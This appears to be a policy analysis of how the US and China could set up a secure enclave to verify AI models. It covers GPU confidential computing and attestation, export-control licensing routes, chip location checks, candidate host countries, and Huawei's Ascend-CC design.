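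Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 server card, another Blackwell product, encrypts data in its memory, which sits outside the chip's package. Alibaba is previewing machines with a 72-gigabyte Blackwell graphics card, but it doesn't advertise a confidential mode for them.

### What a chip needs after delivery

To run an enclave, an owner needs, besides the chip, suitable firmware, a matching driver and a server with a compatible CPU. Inspectors need Nvidia's certificates, revocation data and reference values.

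Drivers are easy to get from Nvidia's public Chinese download site, where Alibaba's guide sends customers. Firmware may be harder to get, because data centres usually receive updates through the server's manufacturer or Nvidia's support service. Alibaba's sample output shows firmware version 96.00.CF.00.05, which worked with the drivers in the guide. Nvidia's newer August 2025 software requires at least version 96.00.D0.00.06 on the H20. If Alibaba's machines still had the older firmware, they would need an update to run that software in confidential mode.

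In the sample output, the verifier follows Nvidia's usual attestation procedure. For the eight-GPU machines, it repeats the procedure for each GPU and each of the four switches connecting them.

Alibaba runs some of the infrastructure for these checks. It distributes a build of Nvidia's verification software from a server in Beijing and runs its own revocation-checking service. That service does not use a fresh random number for each revocation request, so an inspector has less protection against someone replaying an old answer. The inspector could instead check the report with software and revocation data directly from Nvidia.

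Inspectors would need to change one more of Alibaba's defaults. On a single GPU in full confidential mode, Nvidia's driver blocks work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. Alibaba's setup script marks it as ready automatically when the machine starts, which is before the attestation step in the guide. In an enclave, both sides would want to finish attestation before the GPU is marked as ready.

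The sample output shows no check of who owns the chip, where it is or whether the exporter had a license. A smuggled H100 with intact firmware would probably pass the same checks as a licensed one, because its private key is already inside it and Nvidia's reference values apply to a GPU model and software version, not to a particular customer. This is an inference from the procedure, not a test result from a smuggled chip.

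Repairs could complicate verification. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops that salvage components from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. A GPU moved to another board would keep its key, but altered firmware would fail the comparison with Nvidia's reference values. Even if the firmware passed, inspectors would have reason to worry about other changes to the board.

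Using smuggled chips openly would create a bigger problem, because an attestation report identifies the individual chip. American inspectors might be able to trace its original buyer and expose the smuggling route, and Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate if it learned which chip it was. US export rules also forbid anyone from knowingly using or servicing goods exported in violation of them, so Nvidia could not lawfully support the firmware, and American inspectors would need their government's permission to use the machine. China could still use smuggled chips for its own purposes, but it would have good reason to offer legally acquired H20s, H800s or H200s for a joint enclave.

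The table is current as of early December 2026. Its entries on confidential mode rely on Nvidia's August 2025 release notes and Alibaba's service for the eight-GPU H20.

| Chip | Legal route to China | Confidential mode | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Legal sales ended in October 2023 | One GPU; Nvidia gives no separate H800 firmware for the eight-GPU mode | Ageing stock and slower links between GPUs |
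| H20 | License required since April 2025; Nvidia has stopped licensed shipments | One GPU, or eight with unencrypted links | Slow arithmetic |
| H100 | Case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped licensed Hopper shipments | One GPU, or eight with unencrypted links | 80 GB of memory per GPU |
| H200 | Case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia has stopped licensed shipments | One GPU, or eight with unencrypted links | No current supply from Nvidia |
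| B200 | BIS presumes it will refuse a license | Hardware can encrypt links between up to eight GPUs; August 2025 software allowed one GPU per virtual machine | No practical legal route |

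## The case for licensing verification hardware into China

The most direct way to equip an enclave in China would be to carve out verification hardware from the export controls through a license, exception or special review policy. The main argument for doing so is that American inspectors could test a Chinese model without its weights leaving China. If the enclave were abroad, the developer would have to send a copy of the weights, its most valuable asset, to a building where another government controls physical access and the power supply. The copy would be encrypted, but if the encryption failed, the developer could never make the weights secret again. The United States could test its own models at home on the same type of machine, so neither side would have to export weights.

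The shipment could also be small. The number of chips depends on the models and the tests, but a working figure is 64 H200s, or eight standard servers. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.9 million. They would be less than 0.01 percent of the 890,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the January 2026 rule would allow.

Even if China diverted the chips to its own use, which is the obvious objection to licensing them, the loss would be minor because there would be so few. The SemiAnalysis figures discussed earlier imply that a million or more restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, and NewKerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* mentions US prosecutions over billions of dollars' worth. A cluster of 64 H200s also could not train a leading model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about 12 years to perform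 10^25 operations, the training threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Alibaba already rents out confidential-computing machines in Beijing, so an enclave could be built from chips already in China, but one built from newly licensed H200s would be better for two reasons. First, American officials could follow a new H200 from the factory to the enclave and record its identity on the way, whereas an H20 from a Chinese data centre has spent its working life in the hands of the state under inspection. Second, the H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20 and has more memory.

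### The legal routes

| Route | Open to an enclave in China in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| License for H200s | Yes, if BIS approves the application |
| License for Blackwell chips | In law, but BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Data Center Validated End-User program | No |
| General Validated End-User program | Perhaps, for an approved Chinese company |
| License Exception GOV for nuclear and chemical inspections | No |
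| License Exception GOV for US government programs | Perhaps, once the two states have an agreement |
| New exception for verification | Not until BIS writes one |

An ordinary license for H200s is the only route available now without a new agreement or rule. The exporter would have to meet the conditions described earlier, including the ban on access by Chinese military-intelligence staff. The volume cap would hardly affect an export of 64 chips, but Nvidia's decision to stop licensed shipments would be an obstacle. Another American company could apply to export servers it already owns, but it would need Nvidia's help to give the Bureau of Industry and Security the required information on US sales and factory capacity.

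According to Faisal, the defence bill would also give Congress 30 days to block a license for chips slower than Blackwell. It would replace the presumption of denial for Blackwell with a ban of at least 18 months. A state that wanted Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs would then need an exemption in the statute.

Under the Validated End-User program, BIS approves a trusted customer once, and exporters can then ship agreed products to that customer without a separate license each time. BIS extended the program to data centres in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) but excluded every country in Country Group D:5, including China.

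The older part of the program, now called General Validated End-User, does cover China, along with India. The 2024 rule excludes items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons, but BIS controls accelerators on other grounds. The program also allows transfers within the country, which would avoid one of the problems with an H200 license. But a committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments has to approve each customer, based partly on its compliance record and willingness to accept on-site reviews by US officials. A new inspection body would have no compliance record. A Chinese cloud company might have one, but approval would give it standing permission to receive chips that BIS otherwise reviews one application at a time.

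The data-centre version is more useful as a source of conditions, since an enclave would need most of the safeguards it requires. Applicants must describe their round-the-clock monitoring, staff vetting, cybersecurity and plans for reporting incidents, and list their current and potential customers. The host country's government may also have to give the US government assurances about how the site will use the technology.

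### The precedent of nuclear and chemical inspections

US export rules already provide for inspectors' equipment. License Exception GOV lets exporters send many controlled goods to certain government and international bodies without applying for a license. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the exception's terms in *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

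One paragraph covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An exporter may send equipment to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The IAEA may then take the equipment to any country for inspections if it keeps control of the equipment or otherwise safeguards it. The agency must return or destroy equipment it no longer needs. A similar paragraph covers the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which must keep "effective control" of what it receives and protect confidential business information.

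This is close to what an AI enclave would need. Inspectors bring sensitive equipment into a country that could not freely buy it, keep it under their control and take it away afterwards. But exporters cannot use either paragraph to send an H200 to China. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the few exceptions they may use to send advanced chips there, and the only part of GOV it includes is the paragraph on the US government, 15 CFR 740.11(b). The restriction covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and the related z entries for encryption products. In April 2024, BIS clarified in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, published in the Federal Register, that only the listed exceptions apply.

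The IAEA could not avoid the chip restriction by receiving the chips in Vienna, because the restriction applies again when it sends them on to China. The nuclear paragraph also excludes certain encryption products, which can include confidential-computing hardware. Even if BIS lifted the chip restriction, it would still have to address that exclusion.

The paragraph that remains is more promising than its title, "United States Government", suggests. It covers goods that a US agency sends abroad for its own official use or to carry out a program with a foreign government. It also covers goods that a company supplies to support a US agreement with a foreign government, if four conditions hold:

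- the agreement is in force;
- the head of the responsible US agency, or a delegate, has authorised the shipment in writing and specified the items, the recipients and any restrictions;
- the exporter has a contract with a US agency to provide the items;
- BIS does not control the items for reasons of chemical or biological weapons.

None of these conditions limits a chip's speed or excludes China. If Washington and Beijing signed a verification agreement, a US agency could therefore buy H200s, or even Blackwell chips, and place them in an enclave in China without a new rule from BIS. The agency would have to run the program itself, because it may not use the exception merely to forward goods for someone else.

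Three legal questions could still prevent use of the exception. First, the agreement has to be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". BIS has decided that NASA's Space Act Agreements meet this test, but an AI verification agreement would need its own legal basis. Second, the exception does not override every other export rule, so Chinese military or intelligence inspectors might still need a license. Third, an agency cannot use the exception's official-use provision for an export that a statute prohibits. If Congress bans Blackwell exports in the defence bill, lawyers would have to decide whether the ban also covers government programs, unless the bill exempts verification hardware.

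### Writing a new exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing an exception specifically for AI verification. It can act quickly because the export-control statute exempts such rules from the usual procedure, so it issued the January 2026 rule without first asking for public comment. BIS could also adjust GOV itself, as it did in 2024 when it expanded the exception in *Clarification of Controls on Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits*, which dealt with chips that the US government had acquired, tested or used.

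BIS can grant permission quickly, but it can also revoke any exception without notice on national security grounds and order a shipment already at sea to turn around. China would therefore want the agreement to specify what happens to the enclave if the US withdraws permission.

Opponents would object that an exception sets a precedent. Companies could relabel ordinary sales as verification, and a later administration could widen the exception. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Faisal, summed up one aim of the defence bill's chip measures as "Don't send chips to China". Members of Congress who share that view may not accept even 64 chips.

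Under the inspection paragraphs, the recipient is always an inspection body and never a company in the inspected country, which suggests a way to contain the risk. An AI exception could likewise allow shipments only to a US agency or a joint inspectorate, under a named agreement and up to a fixed number of chips. Nvidia could not use this exception to serve commercial customers. The exception would also be far narrower than the January rule, under which BIS already considers commercial sales of the same chips.

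### Chips with built-in controls

Another kind of carve-out would depend on the chip instead of the recipient. If a chip could physically enforce limits on its own use, BIS might exempt it from the license that a normal chip of the same speed would need. BIS raised this possibility in October 2023 in its Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. BIS invited comments on technical measures that would stop buyers from combining many chips to train powerful models, and that might justify an exemption.

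RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp responded in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which examined two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip would run only while it held a valid digital license, which the regulator would have to renew. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip could communicate at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance, so buyers could not combine many groups into a supercomputer. The same month, CNAS (2024) proposed building secure mechanisms into chips so regulators could change export limits through a software update.

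Both RAND designs would suit an enclave. A fixed set would prevent anyone from adding the enclave's chips to a larger cluster. Under offline licensing, the chips would stop working if the agreement collapsed and nobody renewed their licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) later applied the hardware approach to verification as well as export control.

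BIS has not created the exemption. As of July 2026, none of the exceptions open to China is for chips with built-in controls. Nvidia does not sell an H200 with either of RAND's designs, and a chip with either one would be a new product, so it would also fall outside the January rule's case-by-case review.

Later proposals turned to buyers outside China. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, recommended a low limit on small purchases by less trusted countries in the middle tier of US controls. Buyers there could exceed the limit, up to about 1,700 chips, if the extra chips had a new "High Security" certificate from BIS. As in 2023, the incentive for chipmakers was that building in more control would let them sell more chips.

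The Chip Security Act would drop that incentive by making security checks compulsory without opening any destination that is now closed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the checks the department could choose from, including on-site audits, certificates from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, and location checks over a network.

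### How location checks work

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the realistic limit is about 100 kilometres. The host can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but to make it look closer, the host would need something near the server that could sign with the chip's key.

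Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles, enough to tell which country a chip is in almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The article adds that the check cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is using a chip.

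These limits matter more for an enclave than for anti-smuggling work. A location check might show that an H200 was still near Beijing, but not whether someone had moved it from the enclave to a military laboratory across the city. The check also needs a network connection, which inspectors would want to cut while the machine held secret weights. They would have to rely mainly on seals, cameras and their own presence, and use location checks between tests.

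Whether the checks could work on a large scale is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against it. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. For a 64-chip machine that holds another country's secrets, this risk matters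 far more than whether the checks work on a large scale.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking on its own. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company said it would require specialist GPU rental companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Inspectors with H200s would have to confirm each chip's identity through the separate attestation procedure described earlier.

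### A model carve-out

The terms below could form an annex to a US-Chinese agreement, with License Exception GOV or a new exception as the legal basis. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Authority.** The carve-out lasts only while the agreement is in force. The head of a named US agency authorises each shipment in writing and lists the equipment, the recipient and the users.
2. **Chip count.** The site may hold up to 64 H200s and the CPUs they need. A replacement may enter only when a failed chip leaves or both states witness its destruction.
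3. **Sealed site.** The chips stay in one building in China that has no other use. Both states approve its security plan, and no machine connects to an outside network while it holds secret data.
4. **Joint custody.** The US agency owns the chips. Each state has its own lock on the room, its own seals on every server and its own feed from the cameras.
5. **Permitted workloads.** The machines run only agreed tests of finished models, using code that both states have reviewed, compiled and hashed. They may not train models or do commercial or military work.
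6. **Access.** Only people whom both states have approved by name may enter the room or operate the machines.
7. **Inspection.** Inspectors check every chip's identity and attestation report before and after each test. Either state may demand a full count at 24 hours' notice.
8. **Return or destruction.** If the agreement ends, or if one state blocks an inspection for seven days, the chips must leave China within 30 days or both states must witness their destruction.

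Most of these terms have precedents. The written authorisation comes from License Exception GOV, and the rules on return and destruction adapt those for the IAEA. According to CustomsMobile, US rules already require applications to send high-performance computers to certain countries to include a security safeguard plan signed by the user. The short-notice count addresses a weakness in the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so a site that knew the date could remove the evidence beforehand.

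The workload rule needs technical enforcement as well as a promise, because an H200 can run almost any program. The two states could encrypt the machine's disk with a key split between them, and each would release its half only after attestation showed that the machine was running the approved code. Someone could still start the machine from a different disk, but they would have to break both states' seals without being seen on either camera feed.

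Joint custody also limits reverse engineering. China's engineers could learn something by taking an H200 apart, but they can already do that with the Hopper chips in the country. Copying the design would also require advanced chipmaking equipment, which the United States restricts separately. Reverse engineering is a greater concern with Blackwell, the newer design, although smuggled Blackwell racks have reached China too. This greater concern is one reason to begin with H200s, even though they lack encrypted links between GPUs. A team with a chip in its laboratory might look for security flaws instead of copying the design, and any flaw it found could affect every enclave that used the same chip model.

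No contract can stop China from seizing the chips if relations break down, because China controls the police and the roads out. Nvidia could revoke the chips' certificates, and inspectors elsewhere would then reject their attestation reports, but the chips would still run computations. Offline licensing would disable them, but it would also give Washington an off switch inside a Chinese facility, which Beijing might refuse.

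The secrets in the machine would matter more than the hardware. If the enclave tested only Chinese models, the weights in it would belong to a Chinese company, and the main American secret would be the test questions. Inspectors could limit how many questions could leak by bringing in only those for one test at a time and resetting the machine after each test to erase them. If China seized the site during a test, the United States should assume that those questions had leaked and replace them.

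## The case for hosting the enclave outside China

If the enclave were in a third country, no controlled chip would have to enter China. The United States would not need to make an exception to its export controls for China, and the Chinese government would have no machines to seize. A Chinese developer would send its encrypted weights to the site, and inspectors from both states would travel there to run the test.

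The site could also use newer hardware. A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, roughly twice what the full DeepSeek-R1 needs at one byte per parameter. Unlike H200s, B200s could also encrypt the links between them, if Nvidia's software now supports it.

A third country could also guard the building, so neither state would control it. The two states could test American and Chinese models on the same machines under the same rules, which Beijing might find fairer than an arrangement in which American models never leave the United States.

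### The November 2026 rule

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Sending a chip or a copy of software across a border counted as an export, but using a machine remotely from another country did not. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that could not legally be shipped to China.

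The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that opening with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule regulates the chips behind a cloud service rather than the service itself. Its new section 744.24 applies to anyone who exports an advanced chip or moves one between or within foreign countries. They need a license if they know the chip will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5.

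Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,830, so a data centre could offer Chinese companies 757 of them without crossing it. For the B200, at 36,000, the limit is 333. The 64-chip enclave assumed earlier would be well below the threshold, using about 8 percent of it with H200s and 19 percent with B200s. Whether 757 chips would be enough for verification depends on the models and tests.

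BIS reviews applications above the threshold case by case, which gives applicants a better starting point than the presumption of denial for B200s bound for China. Data centres that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) where its earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". In a footnote, it attributes the change to an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule relies on the same product codes as before, and the new name does not create a new class of chip.

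The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Anyone seeking an exemption for verification would probably have to persuade both of them as well as BIS.

BIS already exempts one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a website shows each visitor. They do not count towards the license requirement because BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. A similar argument could apply to an enclave that ran only agreed tests. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so a researcher or company could propose an exemption for machines used solely to test models under an agreement between governments.

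### Hard cases

The threshold seems to apply to all the computing power that a site provides to Chinese companies, not to each customer separately. If a commercial data centre already rents 720 H100s to Chinese firms, adding a 64-chip enclave for Chinese models could push the total past the 757-chip threshold, and the operator would then need licenses for its advanced chips. Morrison Foerster singles out the method of adding up computing power as an issue for public comment. Until BIS clarifies the method, an enclave would be safer in a building with no other Chinese customers.

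BIS also adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two enclaves that kept synchronised copies of their software and data might count as linked, but a machine that is disconnected during tests and sends out only a signed result probably would not.

The rule may cover a Chinese ministry. Its summary refers to "companies" headquartered in China, but the explanation of section 744.24 refers to an "entity", which could easily be read to include a ministry. A joint inspectorate headquartered in Geneva would have a stronger claim to fall outside the rule, but it would be running a Chinese company's model, and the rule covers indirect access and computing power provided "for" a Chinese company as well as "to" one. There is a reasonable argument that the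 computing would not be for the developer's benefit, since the developer would not choose the workload or get any commercial output. An operator planning to exceed the threshold should get a written answer from BIS first.

The license requirement can arise after the chips have been delivered. If a data centre bought 1,000 H200s for European customers and later gave Chinese companies access to all of them, it would need a license at that point, even if it had bought the chips from someone other than the original exporter. A host could not avoid the rule by buying servers assembled abroad, either. US export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption is not available here.

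An enclave in the United States could probably use any number of chips without a license under section 744.24, because the license requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", but a sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Chinese inspectors would still have to be careful about what they examined, because US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

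Apart from its threshold, the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Sending even one H200 to an enclave in any of these countries would require a license. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the main exception is for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, and it requires monthly reports.

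Export licensing complicates the choice of Singapore, which would otherwise be a natural host because its AI safety institute took part in the double-blind test of a Gemini model. An American cloud company could equip an enclave there without a license, but a Singaporean company or a joint inspectorate would need one. If the American company later transferred the chips to the inspectorate, that would probably require a license too. The simplest way to get the hardware into Singapore is therefore to leave an American company in charge of it.

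Software can raise a separate problem in any of these places. Wiley Rein notes that BIS's older position on remote access held only if users could not download the software or receive its code, but joint verification depends on both sides reading and compiling the code. Publicly released source code is largely outside US export controls, so an open test program should cause little trouble. But if an American company let Chinese inspectors take home the private code that runs its model, that could itself be an export.

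### Moving the weights

The harder problem is that a secret model has to leave its developer's country. The main American legal barrier to this is gone. In January 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, that covered "certain advanced, closed-weight, dual-use AI models" (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). That May, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule containing the entry (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The November 2026 rule removed the entry. An American developer can now send ordinary commercial weights to an enclave abroad without a license under 4E091, although a classified or military model would face other restrictions.

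China has no single equivalent of 4E091, but several of its laws could apply to weights.

- **The Data Security Law** (2021) defines data as any record of information, which is broad enough to include weights. Companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have notified it or published a category that covers the data.
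- **The technology-export regulations** require a license for technology on a restricted list. The list includes "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", which might cover a language model. But the regulations concern transfers of technology through trade, investment or cooperation, and a developer could argue that a sealed test transfers nothing, because nobody else gains the use of the model.
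- **The Export Control Law** (2020) covers goods, technology and services with military uses. The government can also impose temporary controls, for up to two years at a time, on items that are not yet on its list.
- **The State Secrets Law** would apply to a model that the government had classified, such as one built for the military.

Beijing can extend these controls quickly. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its restricted list. ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to include its algorithm in a sale. Beijing could also add model weights to the list if it disliked a developer's plan to use a foreign enclave.

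None of these laws necessarily prohibits the transfer. They mostly give the Chinese government a veto, and a government that had signed a verification agreement could approve the transfers it had agreed to. A developer acting alone would be in a much weaker position, and the technology-export regulations forbid even substantive negotiations over restricted technology before the authorities have given preliminary consent. An agreement should name the Chinese agency responsible for approvals and set a deadline for its decisions, or a routine test could wait for months.

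Sending model weights abroad would be unattractive to China even if it were legal. The United States refused a similar transfer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories in other countries, but in 1997 the US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Chemical companies had worried that analysts could learn trade secrets from the samples. China could cite that condition if Washington asked it to send weights abroad, and the weights would expose more than a chemical sample because they are the whole product.

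Open-weight models reduce the need for an enclave. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so American inspectors can download the model and test it on their own computers without an enclave or Chinese permission. Alibaba has also published the weights of many Qwen models, but not of others, such as Qwen3-Max. An enclave is useful mainly for testing closed models and for testing any model before its release, when an agreement could still prevent the release of a dangerous one.

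Models awaiting publication would suit a first trial of a foreign site. If a company plans to publish a model's weights in six weeks, a leak from the enclave would reveal them up to six weeks early. A leak of a model that the company meant to keep closed could erase the whole advantage it gained by training it.

### Which country or body could host it

The table assumes an enclave with 64 B200s and no other Chinese customers at the site.

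| Host | US export license needed? | Who controls the building? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not | US authorities | Chinese weights would be under American police and courts |
| Switzerland or Austria | Probably not, unless the recipient is Chinese-owned | The host state | A neutral government may still cooperate with US intelligence |
| Singapore or Malaysia | Yes, unless the recipient is US-headquartered | The host state | The easy legal route puts an American company in charge |
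| International body in Geneva or Vienna | Probably not | The body, under a treaty with the host state | The two states would first have to create or adapt it |

The United States would be the easiest place to equip the enclave, but China would find it the hardest host to accept. American agents could enter the building with a warrant, and a company with a legal claim against the Chinese developer could ask a court to seize the machines. The US government could also refuse visas to Chinese inspectors. A US site makes more sense for American models, because their weights would stay in the country.

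Hosting the enclave in a neutral state removes the most direct form of American control. But the state would have to be outside the country groups to which exports require a license, which excludes some plausible candidates. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restores older license requirements for several country groups, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Neutrality is also no guarantee against espionage. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments during and after the Cold War. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970 and rigged its products so the agencies could read customers' messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about this since 1993. If someone proposed a Swiss site, Chinese officials would have good reason to raise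 the case and to ask for their own guards, seals and cameras.

An international body could offer stronger legal protection. The IAEA's agreement with Austria makes its Vienna headquarters inviolable, so Austrian police may not enter without the agency's consent. A joint inspectorate with similar status could keep local police and courts away from the weights. It could also employ Chinese and American staff in equal numbers and require one of each to be present whenever anyone opened the machine room.

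The drawback is that a global organisation takes years to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but the OPCW, which implements it, did not begin work until 1997. A two-country commission would be quicker to set up, and it could rent a secure building in Geneva or Vienna under a short treaty with the host. Of the options here, a commission probably gives China the most protection without requiring a US license for the chips, though the site would still be open to American influence.

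### American reach over a foreign site

US export rules continue to apply to an advanced Nvidia chip after it leaves the United States. BIS could change the threshold or require a license for spare parts. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and its listed penalties include import restrictions, new license requirements and a temporary ban on exports to the people or companies involved. A small neutral state might find it hard to keep an enclave open if the US government wanted it closed.

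Nvidia has added its own checks. It requires rental companies outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service records each chip's identity and location, and BIS, the US export control agency, uses those records in its audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia is also applying the remote-access rule to its business worldwide and, as Martin reports, is forming a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers.

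Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now also requires GPU rental companies to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia can take the chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. The company has not published these terms and declined to comment on them.

An inspectorate that rented its machines would therefore probably appear by name in Nvidia's files, and it could lose the hardware if diplomacy were delayed. It could avoid some of this by buying its own servers, since the new requirements apply to rental companies, but it would still need Nvidia's drivers and certificates and be subject to the company's site inspections. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission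 to answer BIS's questions about a test.

China could fairly object that it would be handing its best models to a site within US legal reach. The strongest form of this objection is that Washington could close the site by cutting off updates and replacement chips or by pressing the host to end the arrangement, and China could do little about it. That would stop the tests, but it would not reveal any weights. As long as the developer withheld the decryption key, a US order to the host would produce only encrypted files.

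The reply is weaker as a claim that legal power gives the United States access to the models. To gain access, someone would also have to defeat the chip's protections through a hidden flaw or a physical attack. But American companies designed both the GPU and the CPU, and a successful attack might leave no trace. If the protections failed at an enclave in China, the attacker would still have to get the data out of a building controlled by Chinese guards, whereas at a foreign site the weights would already be outside China.

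## The case for using Chinese accelerators

An enclave in China built from Chinese chips would keep Chinese weights in the country, and the US government could not disable it by withholding parts or updates. A Chinese company selling the chips inside China would not need a US license.

With Chinese accelerators, China would also not have to rely on an American root of trust. If the accelerator came from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a Chinese company would install the keys and publish the certificates, reference values and revocation list, as Nvidia does for the H100.

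The third advantage would grow over time, because Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and more Chinese AI work is therefore likely to run on domestic accelerators. An enclave of H200s could test a finished Chinese model that was trained on Huawei chips, but only those Huawei chips could sign the training certificates that Baker and colleagues propose.

American participants might still need permission from Washington. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D accelerators anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably used controlled American technology to obtain them. American inspectors would want written authorisation before testing one.

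### How Ascend-CC works

The most detailed public design for a Chinese confidential-computing accelerator comes from Huawei's research centre in Zurich. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built on the Ascend 910A, an older Huawei accelerator, which the company calls a neural processing unit (NPU). A later version of the paper, *GUARDAIN*, adds tests of training and describes the design's limits more fully.

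The design assumes that three parties distrust one another: the model's owner, the data's owner and the company running the computer. In an enclave, the first two would be the Chinese developer and the American inspectors with their secret questions. They trust only the NPU and assume that the CPU, operating system, drivers and AI software may all be hostile. Inspectors would therefore have to check one root of trust, instead of the H100's two.

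A test would run as follows.

1. **Start-up.** A security module on the NPU holds a private key. The chip measures its firmware as it boots and sends signed measurements to both owners, who can reject an old or altered version. Each owner then agrees a separate encryption key with the chip.
2. **Loading.** The developer encrypts the weights and the small programs, called operators, that carry out the model's calculations. The inspectors encrypt their questions. The host computer copies all of this into the NPU's memory but cannot read it.
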